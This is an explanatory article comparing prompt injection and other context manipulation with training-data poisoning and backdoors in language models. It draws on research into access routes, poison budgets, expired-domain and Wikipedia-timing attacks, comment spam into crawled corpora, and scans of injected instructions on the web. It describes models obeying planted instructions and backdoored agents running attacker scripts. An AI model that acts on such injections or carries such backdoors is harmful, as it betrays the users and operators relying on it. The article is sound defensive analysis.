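# Manipulated context and poisoned training data: how the two threats to language models differ

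## What do the two kinds of attack change?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, how a text should continue. Attackers can make one misbehave by altering the text it reads while it answers, for example by hiding an instruction in a web page that a user asks it to summarise. They can also alter the text it learns from, perhaps months before anyone asks it a question. Both attacks can produce the same wrong answer, but they change different parts of the system, which affects who can mount the attack, how long it lasts and whether anyone can repair the damage.

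### Weights and context

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers inside it that turn input text into output text. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion of them. The first stage of training, pretraining, uses by far the most data, mostly text from the web. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to follow instructions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, or into an agent, which acts through tools such as a browser or a mail account. A model trained to follow the instructions in its input is called instruction-tuned, and this is the kind most people use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes in its developer glossary that Claude is not a bare language model because it has already been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller dataset.

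Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. A model can answer a million questions without any of those numbers changing.

The context is all the text a model reads for one answer: the system prompt (standing instructions from the application's developer), any worked examples, the user's message, retrieved documents, results from tools, and notes the application has kept from earlier sessions. In *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, Anthropic compares the context to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the data the model learned from. Current flagship Claude models can hold up to a million tokens (the word-pieces in which models process text) in context, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for ordinary users.

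The same tutorial explains that the application sends the whole context again at every turn, so a chatbot that seems to remember a remark from ten minutes ago is rereading it. If someone deletes the remark from the context, the chatbot answers as though nobody had made it, unless the application has also saved it in a stored memory. The user writes only part of the context, because the application inserts a good deal of text before the user's first word and an agent adds more as it searches and reads.

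### Two ways to teach a task

A developer can adapt a model to a particular job through its context or its weights. With in-context learning, the developer puts instructions or demonstrations (worked input-output examples) in the context and leaves the weights alone. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on examples of the job.

The contrast in this form goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. It described fine-tuning as typically needing thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. Its "few-shot" alternative put 10 to 100 demonstrations in the prompt, about as many as fitted in a window of 2,048 tokens, and the results were often much worse than those of the best fine-tuned models of the time. Since then, windows have grown nearly 500-fold, models have improved a great deal, and developers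 have moved many jobs that once called for fine-tuning into the prompt. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes how this shifted the cost of specialising a model from training to each answer.

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) describes the two methods as two ways to give a model the same dataset D. When D is in the context, the model keeps its original weights θ₀, computes a temporary memory Z from D, and predicts the answer to a question Q as p(Q | Z; θ₀). When the model is fine-tuned on D, its weights change to θ(D), and it predicts p(Q | ∅; θ(D)), where ∅ means that nothing from D remains in the context.

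If an attacker replaces a few lines of D that the model reads in its context, the weights θ₀ stay the same, and only answers computed with those lines present can go wrong. If the model is fine-tuned on D instead, the altered lines help determine the weights θ(D), so they can affect any later answer, even when the text is no longer in the context.

However, the same text can have different effects in context and in training data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave invented facts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, either in its context or by fine-tuning. One dataset described fictional celebrities. For some of them, the training text always put the name before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. With the whole dataset in context, the model scored near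 the maximum. After plain fine-tuning it scored near zero, because it always chose names that had come last in training sentences, and those belonged to other celebrities.

Fine-tuning does not always perform worse than in-context learning. Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone gave some above-chance performance on reversed questions when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), which used artificial languages with known grammars, fine-tuning beat in-context learning on material like the training examples and matched it on material unlike them. All of this work used honest data, but it suggests that an attacker cannot assume a text that works in a prompt will also work as training data, or the reverse.

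### Changing what the model reads

Context-time manipulation changes a model's behaviour by altering its input when it answers, without altering its weights. Its best-known form is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that the model should treat only as data.

Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio to force recruitment spam* describes a harmless case. In May 2026 a software developer known as tmuxvim, tired of automated messages from recruiters, added a note to the "About" section of a LinkedIn profile. The note told any AI scanning the page to address its owner as "My Lord" and to write in the Old English of about 900 AD. A recruiter's message then began "My Lord Arthur" and described, in something resembling Old English, a firm that fights financial crime. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, had reported a similar prank in 2025, when Cameron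 Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, got a flan recipe in a recruiter's message by asking for one in a profile. Both people did this by editing their own profiles, without any access to the recruiters' software.

It was enough because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, traces many of the security problems of language-model applications to this fact. It compares the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. A prompt injection is indirect when the instructions come from a third party, as they did on LinkedIn, and direct when the user of the system types them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*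 (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses the term "jailbreaking" for getting a model to break its safety policies, which may or may not be the aim of a prompt injection.

An attacker can also manipulate the context without giving any instruction, by altering the demonstrations. For example, in a prompt that teaches a model to sort film reviews, someone could swap the labels so that warm reviews count as "negative" and hostile ones as "positive". *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports tests of such swaps on eight classification tasks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. Its average accuracy was 69.5% with no demonstrations and 79.3% with eight correct ones. Accuracy fell as more labels were swapped, but the model never adopted the reversed scheme. An attacker could therefore have made the model less accurate without being able to dictate its answers.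 The experiments covered only small models, and a larger one might adopt the reversed scheme more readily.

### Changing what the model learned

Training-data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Often the attacker wants the behaviour to stay hidden until a particular word, phrase or situation, called the trigger, appears. The hidden behaviour is called a backdoor.

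Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, built a harmless one. They took a half-trained version of Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion weights, and continued its pretraining with some poisoned examples mixed into the ordinary text. The examples taught it to switch from English to German after a certain trigger. The team then measured three things:

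- the attack success rate, here the share of texts containing the trigger in which the model switched language;
- the share of texts without the trigger in which it kept to English;
- the share of texts containing a similar but different string in which it kept to English.

Right after the poisoning, the model switched almost every time the trigger appeared, and it behaved no worse on other texts. This makes a backdoor hard to detect, because a tester who does not know the trigger sees a normal model.

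A backdoor needs a trigger in the context as well as corrupted weights. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) divides the attack into an injection phase, when the attacker corrupts training, and an activation phase, when an input containing the trigger reaches the finished model. The trigger may be meaningless in itself and would do little to a clean model. After planting a backdoor, an attacker must still get the trigger into someone's context, unless they chose one that people will type on their own.

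Some poisoning needs no trigger. Suppose someone slips a batch of recipes for tomato soup with cinnamon into a cooking assistant's training data. The assistant then recommends cinnamon to anyone who asks about tomato soup, and nobody has to add anything to the question. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "identity trigger", after the identity function in mathematics, which returns its input unchanged. The line between poisoning with and without a trigger is a little blurry, since a backdoor's trigger can itself be a topic or a style of sentence. A workable test is whether someone must alter the input before the planted behaviour appears.

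### A word with several meanings

Fendley and colleagues complain that researchers use "poisoning" for different things. Some use it only for tampering with data that the victim then trains on, while others also use it for model poisoning, where the attacker controls the training and gives the victim a finished, corrupted model.

"Poisoning" has since come to cover attacks on the context as well. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list retrieval stores (the document collections an application searches to answer a question), tool descriptions and memories, along with training data, among the things people now describe as poisoned. Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, separate "test-time poisoning", which works through prompts, demonstrations or system instructions and leaves the weights alone, from "train-time poisoning". *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) uses "context poisoning"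 for contaminating data that several apps share within one chat session, and treats it as a more persistent relative of indirect prompt injection. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) tests "KB poisoning", the planting of malicious text in a chatbot's knowledge base, but rules data poisoning out of scope because that attack targets the weights.

Below, "poisoning" without a qualifier means training-data poisoning. Malicious text in a retrieval store, a tool description or a stored memory counts as context-time manipulation, because it reaches the model through the context and doesn't change the weights. Planting such text in a stored memory is still called memory poisoning, its usual name.

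### An email sorter, built three ways

Take a company that receives thousands of customer emails a day and wants software to sort them into "refund", "complaint" and "other". Its engineers could build the sorter in any of these ways:

- (a) They take an instruction-tuned model and write a prompt that explains the three labels and shows a few demonstrations. They train nothing. For each email the context holds the instructions, the demonstrations and the email.
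- (b) They take an instruction-tuned model and fine-tune it on emails that staff have already labelled. The finished sorter knows the job from its weights, and it probably keeps much of its general habit of following instructions.
- (c) They take a base model and fine-tune it on this one task, with no instructions at all. An email goes in and a label comes out. Nobody has ever trained this model to do what a text tells it to do.

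All three read email from strangers. They also rely on a pretrained model from elsewhere, so a backdoor in that model's pretraining data could reach any of them. Only (b) and (c) have the company's own labelled data, which somebody could tamper with.

Comparing the dangers requires a threat model for each, which is a description of what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. For example, a customer might want a complaint to land in the refund queue. The customer may guess that a model sorts the mail, but can reach only the inbox and change only the wording of an email. A temporary worker who labels old emails for build (b) might want all mail from one sender to count as "refund". This worker can change part of the training set but may never see the live system. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training examples at will and wants the model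 to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent.

Such a statement shows what an attack requires but not how much anyone should worry. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang therefore distinguish "attack" from "risk", which combines likelihood, exposure and impact.

Five points of comparison cover most of the differences between the two kinds of attack. Access is what the attacker must be able to reach, such as an inbox or a training set. The poison budget is how much malicious text the attacker has to plant, as a count or as a share of the data. Persistence is how long the effect lasts, and whether it survives further training or the end of a conversation. Detectability is whether anyone can find the malicious text or notice its effect, and whether they can then undo it. Responsibility is who should have prevented the attack and who answers for the harm. This is rarely obvious because, as Vassilev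 and colleagues observe, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application.

Build (a) gives the temporary worker nothing to mislabel, but it exposes a model trained to follow instructions to mail that anybody can send. Moving from (b) or (c) to (a) exchanges a durable risk for a per-query one only if three conditions hold. First, attackers must have a realistic way to poison the company's labelled emails, and that risk must matter beside the risk from the pretraining data all three builds inherit. Second, build (a) must be easier to steer through an email than the build it replaces. This could be true for one of (b) and (c) but not the other, since only (b) starts from a model that follows instructions. Third, the harm from one manipulated email must end with that email. This is plausible for a sorter that attaches a label and keeps no record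 of the email, but much less so for an agent that pays out the refund itself or writes what it has read into a memory.

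## What must each attacker be able to reach?

The customer who might cheat the email sorter can write to its inbox, and the temporary worker can write to its training set, but neither can easily do what the other does. In larger systems, too, text enters the model or its context at several places, and different people can reach each place at different times.

### Four kinds of access

The taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST (2025) lists four capabilities that an attacker on a generative AI system might have:

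- training data control, the ability to insert or change some of the training examples;
- query access, the ability to send the model inputs and read its answers;
- resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read while it answers;
- model control, the ability to change the weights themselves, for example through a fine-tuning service or because the developer has published them.

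Training-data poisoning uses control over training data, direct prompt injection needs only query access, and indirect prompt injection needs control over resources the model reads, such as web pages or documents. An attacker who controls the model itself can skip planting data. NIST classifies attackers' knowledge separately from their access. A "white-box" attacker knows the whole system, including its weights, a "black-box" attacker knows little beyond what an ordinary user can find out, and a "gray-box" attacker falls in between.

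| Entry point | Who can write there | Capability | What they must know | When they must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web, before a crawl | Site owners, commenters, wiki editors, buyers of expired domains | Training data control | Which kinds of page crawlers collect and filters keep | Before the crawl, often months before anyone uses the model |
| Fine-tuning data | Staff, labelling contractors, dataset suppliers | Training data control | The task and the format of the examples | Before the training run |
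| System prompt and demonstrations | The developer, staff with access, suppliers of tools | No exact match | How the application assembles its context | Any time before the query |
| Retrieved pages and emails | Anyone who can publish a page or send mail | Resource control | That a model will probably read the text | Before the model reads it |
| The user's message | The user | Query access | Nothing beyond the interface | During the conversation |

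### The public web before a crawl

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that releases a snapshot of two to three billion pages each month. Anyone with a website can write something that may end up there, but it is harder to be confident that it will.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to get that confidence. One works on datasets that contain only web addresses and captions, so every user has to download the content themselves. Domain names expire, so an attacker can buy an expired domain from the list and serve different content to everyone who downloads later. The attacker needs to know only the list, which its maintainers publish, and does not have to time anything. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M,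 two large collections of captioned images. They bought some expired domains from ten such datasets, answered requests for the images with an error message, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

The other way was to edit Wikipedia articles just before they were copied for a snapshot. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but training datasets draw on periodic snapshots, which keep whatever an article contained when it was copied. English articles were copied in a fixed order starting on the 1st and the 20th of each month, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when most of them would be copied to within about half an hour. Without making any edits, they estimated that an attacker could have got malicious text into 6.5% of English articles, although edit limits and bans would probably have kept the real figure lower. Their estimates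 for many smaller Wikipedias were higher, at up to 25.3%.

The researchers also looked for signs that somebody had already bought domains for this purpose. In one dataset they found a domain that had a new owner and now served different images, but the owner was a speculator showing advertisements. After the researchers' warning, the maintainers of six datasets began to publish cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that let a downloader detect changed content. Rejecting every image that fails this check would also discard a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most mismatches occurred because sites had resized or re-encoded the images.

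Both methods depend on a source whose contents or schedule the attacker knows in advance, and such sources make up a small part of the training data. Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent, openly documented pretraining corpus. The rest comes from pages that nobody can list beforehand.

### The chances of a planted comment

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked what an attacker could do with those other pages. Their attacker has no more access than any visitor to a website, but runs software that automatically posts comments on a large number of sites. The attacker does not know which pages a crawler will collect and cannot interfere with the training process, but can download the filtering tools that some developers publish and use them to test the comments.

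The team estimated the chance that a comment planted this way ends up in a training corpus by multiplying three probabilities.

*The page accepts comments: 3.4%.* Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release and looked for the marks of comment systems.

Before training, software strips menus and other clutter from each page and keeps the plain text. The team replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with planted ones, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran a standard extractor on those pages. The extractor captured the planted comment 71.9% of the time.

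The team applied the filters published for Dolma 3, and 5.5% of the pages passed. Rules about length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8%, a test for English let through 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier let through 47.1% of the pages that remained.

Multiplied together:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

This is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. If 250 poisoned documents are enough to create a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found, an attacker who chose pages at random would need to try about 190,000.

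That figure could be too high, because software can easily skip pages without comment sections. A comment on a page that has one has about a 4% chance of ending up in the training data, so 250 documents would take some 6,300 comments. The figure could also be too low. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only about 23% of pages with comment systems let visitors post without an account. Site owners also block bots on their servers, which a saved copy of a page does not reveal. The estimate also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already visited, so it leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns after the comment appears. Large AI companies may crawl and filter pages differently from the way Dolma 3 does. Still, automated posting can produce even several hundred thousand comments, so the route looks open to a determined spammer, though most of the comments would be wasted.

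The choice of page seems to matter more than the wording of the comment. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, telling it which ones had passed the filters, but the pass rate did not rise significantly. The filters score whole pages, so whether a short comment passes depends mostly on the article it appears under.

Some developers have a language model rephrase web text before training on it. In a test on poisoned pages, claims that one company was better than another survived rephrasing in 65.3% of cases, compared with 6.7% for a meaningless trigger string and 1.2% for blocks of random characters. An opinion in ordinary prose is therefore much easier to get into a rephrased corpus than a conventional backdoor.

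Advertisements do not get into training data through Common Crawl, although quickly buying space on thousands of respectable sites would seem simpler than posting comments. Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, without running the scripts that fetch advertisements. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in archived pages, and 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but three quarters of the advertising units were in frames from other sites, which text extraction cannot read. None of the text that did appear came from an advertiser.

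Poisoned text that gets into the training corpus may not affect the finished assistant. The team trained small models, of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on text that included claims favouring one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault. When 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned, the largest base model preferred the favoured name in 71.5% of test pairs, against 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, the poisoned model preferred it in 54.0% of pairs and the clean model in 51.3%. Comments would supply far less than 0.1% of the tokens, since each is a small part of its page, but the base model still reached 63.7% with only 0.001% poisoned. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that attackers can poison a base model than that they can poison an assistant.

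### Fine-tuning data and its suppliers

Far fewer people can write to a fine-tuning set than to the web, but most of what they write gets used, whereas web text must first be crawled and pass several filters. The temporary worker in build (b) needs to know what the examples look like and which label to falsify, and has to finish before the training run. If the company retrains the sorter every quarter, the opportunity comes back every quarter.

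People other than staff can also have access. NIST notes that developers of assistants may deliberately collect instruction examples and ratings of answers from large numbers of people. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add suppliers of adapters (small add-on sets of weights) or model updates, and anyone who can tamper with the model files, software packages and plug-ins that a developer downloads. A supplier of a finished model has model control and needs no access to the company's data.

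Customers are on the list too, because they wrote every email in the sorter's training set, although staff chose the labels. NIST calls an attack "clean-label" poisoning when the attacker controls an example but not its label. A customer attacking this way would have much less power than the temporary worker and would have to guess that the company will one day train on its email.

### Delivering the trigger

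According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs to the finished model, so an attacker who plants one usually still has to control the inputs to use it.

Sometimes the attacker can type a backdoor's trigger directly. A phrase planted in the data that trains an assistant to refuse harmful requests might later work as a universal jailbreak, and anyone who knows the phrase then needs only query access. To target someone else's conversation, the attacker must get the trigger into a page, document or email that the other person's model reads. That requires resource control, which is enough for a prompt injection without a backdoor. The backdoor could still be worth the extra work, because a filter that searches for instructions would find none in a harmless-looking trigger word.

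A planted belief, like the one in the Citroën experiment, needs no trigger. If an attack does need one, the attacker can choose a common topic or a brand name that users are likely to mention themselves. The temporary worker can do this easily by using a sender's address as the trigger, because every email from that sender contains it.

In all these cases, the attacker has to plant the poison before training and deliver the trigger after release, and in between may not know whether the poison got in or which products use the model. Rewriting of the kind that Graf and colleagues tested makes the attack harder, since harmful answers survived it in 70% of cases but the trigger string attached to them survived in only 6.7%.

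### System prompts and demonstrations

The developer writes the system prompt and the demonstrations, so they are the best-protected part of the context. None of NIST's four capabilities quite describes changing them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang come closer with their "insider or operator", who has privileged access to prompts, data stores or deployment settings. This attacker must know how the application assembles its context, and can act at any time. The change applies to every query until someone corrects it.

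Outsiders can reach this part when the application fills it automatically. If build (a) picks its demonstrations from recently sorted emails to keep them up to date, a customer's email can become a demonstration and influence how the sorter treats other people's mail. Suppliers of outside tools can reach an agent through the tool descriptions they write, which the agent reads to learn what each tool does. Content from outside can also get into an assistant's stored memories.

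### Retrieved pages and emails

To manipulate a model's context, an outsider only needs to place text where the model will read it, such as in an email or a page that a search tool might return. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the weights, because the most common injections are generic orders to drop the current task. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) found such an order in 99% of the injected instructions they collected from the web.

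Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that indirect prompt injections may be possible without any direct input from the user, as when an assistant processes incoming material on its own.

Manipulated text has to be in the context before the model reads it, but a minute before can be enough. An attacker who controls a page can reword it as often as they like and test it on the same public assistant the victim uses. Someone who poisons pretraining data may wait many months for one result and cannot revise the text once training has started.

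The attacker cannot easily control whether the model reads this particular text. A model that handles an inbox will almost certainly read an email sent there. Whether it reads a web page depends on what people ask and how the search tool ranks its results, so an attacker may have to make the page popular by ordinary means.

### The user's own message

A malicious user can query the model and see every answer, so they can revise an attack quickly. NIST lists three aims: getting harmful output that the developer has tried to prevent, extracting private information such as the system prompt, and misusing the tools that an agent controls. Knowing the model's weights helps but is not essential, since researchers have optimised attack text on openly available models and found that it also worked on closed ones.

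When the attacker is the user in an ordinary chat, only the attacker sees the result, which limits the damage to others unless the application holds their data or can act on their behalf. The user can also be the victim, because a contract or web article they paste into the chat may contain an attacker's instructions. That attack is an indirect injection, even though the user entered the text.

### What people have actually planted

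Two groups searched Common Crawl for injected instructions in 2026. Google published its scan in April, the same week as a similar report from the security company Forcepoint, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google's team first searched for familiar wordings, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Google's Gemini model then classified the purpose of each suspicious text and whether it fit the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. This filtering was necessary because most of the raw matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

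What remained fell into several groups:

- pranks, such as hidden instructions to change the assistant's tone;
- guidance from site owners who wanted AI summaries to include some extra context;
- attempts to make assistants promote one business over its competitors;
- attempts to keep AI agents away, including one page that led them to an endless stream of text;
- malicious instructions, to send out a user's data or delete the files on a user's machine.

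The number of malicious cases grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the starting number could have been very small. Most of the malicious examples looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and few used the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login, so the scan also missed most social media and would probably not have found the "My Lord" instruction on LinkedIn.

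Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 release, for 3,963 wordings. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as real injections. These were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They also used two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387.

Most of these are not attacks in the usual sense. In the Common Crawl part, site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections, people posting on platforms (job advertisements, for instance) wrote 17.6%, and commenters wrote 1.8%. The largest group, 8,894 of the full set, was meant to make a model produce rubbish. Several thousand more were meant to assert copyright or privacy, or to expose AI bots, and thirteen were meant to extract data. In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised pages containing such text. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed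 the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. So far the open web contains many crude injections, mostly from people who resent automated visitors, and few that pose a serious threat. The injections in private emails and documents, which neither scan covered, could be quite different.

There is less evidence of poisoned training data, and it is harder to interpret. The leading suspect is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 sites in the network, which republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own material (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, March 2025). The American Sunlight Project, a research group, had warned a month earlier that the network seemed to be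 aimed more at chatbots than at human readers.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council think tank's research lab DFRLab, looked for the network in training data. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The lab could not test whether any model had learned from them. The largest base model available to it, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before most of the articles existed, so the lab tested older material. It gave Llama the opening sentence of a January 2023 article in which the Russian state outlet RT repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.

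Other operations failed. The lab could recover nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. The Chinese-linked Glassbridge sites loaded their articles with scripts, so the archive had saved empty pages. Advertisements fail for the same reason in the work of Graf and colleagues. Press releases on the Glassbridge sites did not need scripts, and Llama could recite one of them.

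DFRLab found that the training data of one base model contained propaganda and that the model had memorised some of it. This finding is narrower than the lab's conclusion that training data "has already been compromised". The lab did not test whether an assistant built on that model tells users the story is true. It is also unclear whether RT published the article with language models in mind, as the word "poisoning" implies.

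The short list of known poisoning cases is weak evidence that poisoning is rare, even beside 15,387 confirmed injections, because the two records measure different things. An injection has to contain an instruction, so a search for familiar wordings can find it, while a poisoned document may be an ordinary paragraph praising a car. The scans also counted attempts, whether or not any model obeyed, while DFRLab looked for traces inside a finished model. If attempts were counted on both sides, the 40,000 Pravda pages might count as poisoning and reverse the comparison, but that depends on what their publishers intended. Most large developers also keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot search it for poisoned documents.

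### One page, both attacks

The Pravda pages also show that an attacker can reach both the context and the training data by publishing once. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found content from the network in answers by ChatGPT and Gemini. Those answers may have come from web search, in which case the content was in the context and did not come from the weights. The same pages were also accumulating in Common Crawl, where they may influence future models. A developer can block the sites from its search tool in a day, but this does not remove copies already in a training set.

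Where text sits on a web page affects whether it can reach a model through its context, its training data or both. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, such as headers, metadata and code comments. An agent that reads the raw page may receive them, but text extraction would probably remove most of them before training. Visible prose can reach a model either way. An advertisement cannot get into a text corpus, but an agent that works from browser screenshots could read it.

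The email sorter has the same overlap on a small scale. A customer's message is context when it arrives. If the company later fine-tunes build (b) on its archived mail, the same message becomes training data, with whatever label the sorter or a staff member gave it.

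## How much malicious text does each attack need?

A customer's email to the sorter might be forty words long, while the temporary worker might have to mislabel hundreds of old messages. Comparing the two attacks takes care because researchers measure them in different units. For poisoned training data, they report the share of the corpus that an attacker controls or the number of documents planted. For altered demonstrations, they count the altered demonstrations, and a prompt may hold only eight in total. An injected instruction is usually short, so the important number is how often the attacker can try.

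Whether an attack needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents matters most for pretraining. Souly and colleagues note that earlier work assumed an attacker who controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. A model with 13 billion weights trains on about 260 billion tokens, so 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length they used. Attacking a larger model would take more. If the attack instead takes a fixed number of documents, it gets no harder as models grow, and it may get easier because a bigger corpus offers more places to plant them.

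### Two hundred and fifty documents

To find out which assumption holds, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch and published the results in October 2025. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The team trained every size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common estimate of the most efficient amount, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions and trained each combination with three random seeds.

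The backdoor made the model write gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The team measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training.

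Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about as well on the largest, 13-billion-parameter model, even though the poisoned share of its training text was over twenty times smaller. The backdoor also took hold after roughly the same number of poisoned documents in each model.

The experiments that trained Pythia to switch to German showed the same pattern. The team varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. But the model needed more of them when the team packed many into one batch, the group of texts a model processes before each update to its weights. Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor requires a certain number of successive updates that include some poison. This would rarely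 hinder a real attacker, whose documents would be scattered thinly through the corpus.

Poisoning fine-tuning takes fewer examples. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo, by then an old model, to answer in German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples pushed the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

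For the Llama experiments they fitted a formula, where n is the size of the dataset, β the number of poisoned examples and ASR the attack success rate:

ASR ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this formula, an attack needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 to succeed 80% of the time, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The team says other formulas might fit the same points, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable. The developer's settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. When the team cut GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) to a sixteenth, the number of examples needed rose from 20 to 90.

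### Harder behaviour costs more

Souly and colleagues tested two simple behaviours, gibberish and a switch of language, partly because they could measure both in a base model without further training. They did not show that 250 documents can plant a more elaborate behaviour, or that the backdoor survives the kind of post-training that turns a base model into a product.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens, then post-trained them on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was supposed to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if any of 32 tries produced the malicious command.

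With 250 documents, the success rate was 0.0% in all five runs, which included every model size. With 2,500 documents, the best result was 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000, it was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. These were single runs, so chance may explain much of the variation. But the largest model trained on two and a half times as much text as the middle one, and the attack succeeded far less often with the same 50,000 documents. That seems more consistent with dilution by clean text than with a constant number of documents being enough. Somebody would have to repeat the experiments with several seeds to find out.

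The attack did work when 0.1% of the corpus, or roughly 500,000 documents, was poisoned. At that level, its success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model depended heavily on the trigger. It averaged 92.7% when the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, and 10.5% when it was a rare string in a message attached to an unrelated task.

The style of the poisoned documents also mattered. The 92.7% result came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how some software behaves. Documents that acted out a conversation between a user and an agent reached only 3.2% with the same budget and trigger, so an attacker who chose the wrong style could plant half a million documents with little effect.

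Document counts are also hard to compare because documents vary in length. The documents in this experiment averaged about 200 tokens, and those of Souly and colleagues about 1,680, so 2,500 of the short ones contain about as much text as 250 of the long ones. This accounts for some of the gap between the two papers but not all of it, since 2,500 short documents still had almost no effect.

A similar gap exists in fine-tuning. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 runs that fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to make a hidden tool call whenever a trigger appeared. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor (defined as a success rate of at least 90%), even when poison made up nearly half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed.

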